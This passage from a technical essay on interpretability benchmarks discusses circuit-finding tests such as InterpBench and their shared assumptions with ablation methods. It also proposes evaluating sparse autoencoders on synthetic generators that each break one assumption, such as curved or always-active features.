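*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends the collection with the same training procedure. Of 30 candidate programs, 21 produced transformers that failed a check on new inputs and one did not compile in time, which left eight. Discarding the failures is necessary, since a transformer that doesn't carry out the program has no known answer. But if the harder programs failed more often, the remaining circuits are unusually easy to train and perhaps also easy to find.

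Many circuit-finding methods work by replacing a component's activation and measuring how much the output changes. InterpBench uses the same operation in training, so that replacing a component affects the output if it belongs to the circuit and not otherwise. The methods and the benchmark therefore share a definition of what belongs to a circuit. They may also both treat whole attention heads and the layers between them as the units of analysis, though a real network could spread one step of a computation over parts of many components.

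Backup components show how this could make a method look better than it is. Suppose two heads compute the same answer and the output is correct if either one works. Replacing one head at a time doesn't change the output, so a simple search misses both. A circuit that assigns each step to a single head contains no such pair. InterpBench can still expose a method that fails under favourable conditions, and its learned weights make it a harder test than Tracr's compiled ones. To measure the effect of redundancy, a researcher could train a matching set of transformers with a backup for one head in each circuit.

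### Breaking one assumption at a time

The same approach would work for SAEs. A researcher would score one method on a generator that matches it, then on several generators that each break one assumption, and report how far the score falls each time. The table lists changes suggested by the evidence above.

| Assumption | Change to the generator | Reason to try it |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has one direction | Place some features on circles | Days and months in language models |
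| Feature weights vary freely | Make the weights in each group add up to 1 | Weighted averages in attention heads |
| Every feature is sparse | Add a few features that are always active | Position information in DINOv2 |
| Co-occurrence is simple | Choose features that fire together by their similarity | Structured activations in GPT-2 |

Each change to the generator should keep everything else fixed. To test curvature, for example, a researcher could start with many planes, each containing four directions at right angles, with only one direction per plane firing at a time. This fits the sparse linear model exactly. The researcher could then allow 8 angles, then 16, and finally any angle on the circle, while keeping the planes, firing rates and strengths the same. An SAE with four directions and one active latent per plane would miss none of the squared length with the original four angles,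 and 18% of it once any angle is allowed.

The score has to make sense for every version. The cosine with a planted direction is meaningless for a circle, but the test can measure how much of a feature's contribution the best small group of latents reconstructs. Bhalla and colleagues use this measure, which also works for straight features. For nonnegative latents, the group should be large enough to cover the shape, which takes at least three latents for a circle.

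A fall in the score could also mean that the new data are harder for every method. Comparing the score with that of classifiers trained on the planted features' labels can separate the two explanations. In SynthSAEBench, the best original SAE reached 90% of such classifiers' F1. If a new generator lowered the SAE's F1 to 0.70 and the classifiers' to 0.80, the SAE would still reach 88% of their score, and most of the fall would come from harder data.

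The method should first be run with the same settings it used on the matching generator. A second run with new settings would show how much of the lost performance is recoverable through tuning. Combining a few of the changes is also worthwhile, since a method might handle circles or dense features alone but fail when both are present.

The comparison has to use weaker scores on real activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) first tests a method on synthetic data, then trains it three times on activations from real models and measures how well the results agree. Agreement is useful, but several runs can share the same error, and the circle example shows that perfect reconstructions can disagree.

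Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features and a soft form of competition between features to SynthSAEBench. They also suggest comparing how SAEs train on different synthetic models with how SAEs train on language models, to learn which hypothesis about features is more plausible. This comparison could rule out a generator if SAEs behave very differently on it than on language models, but a match would not prove the generator right.
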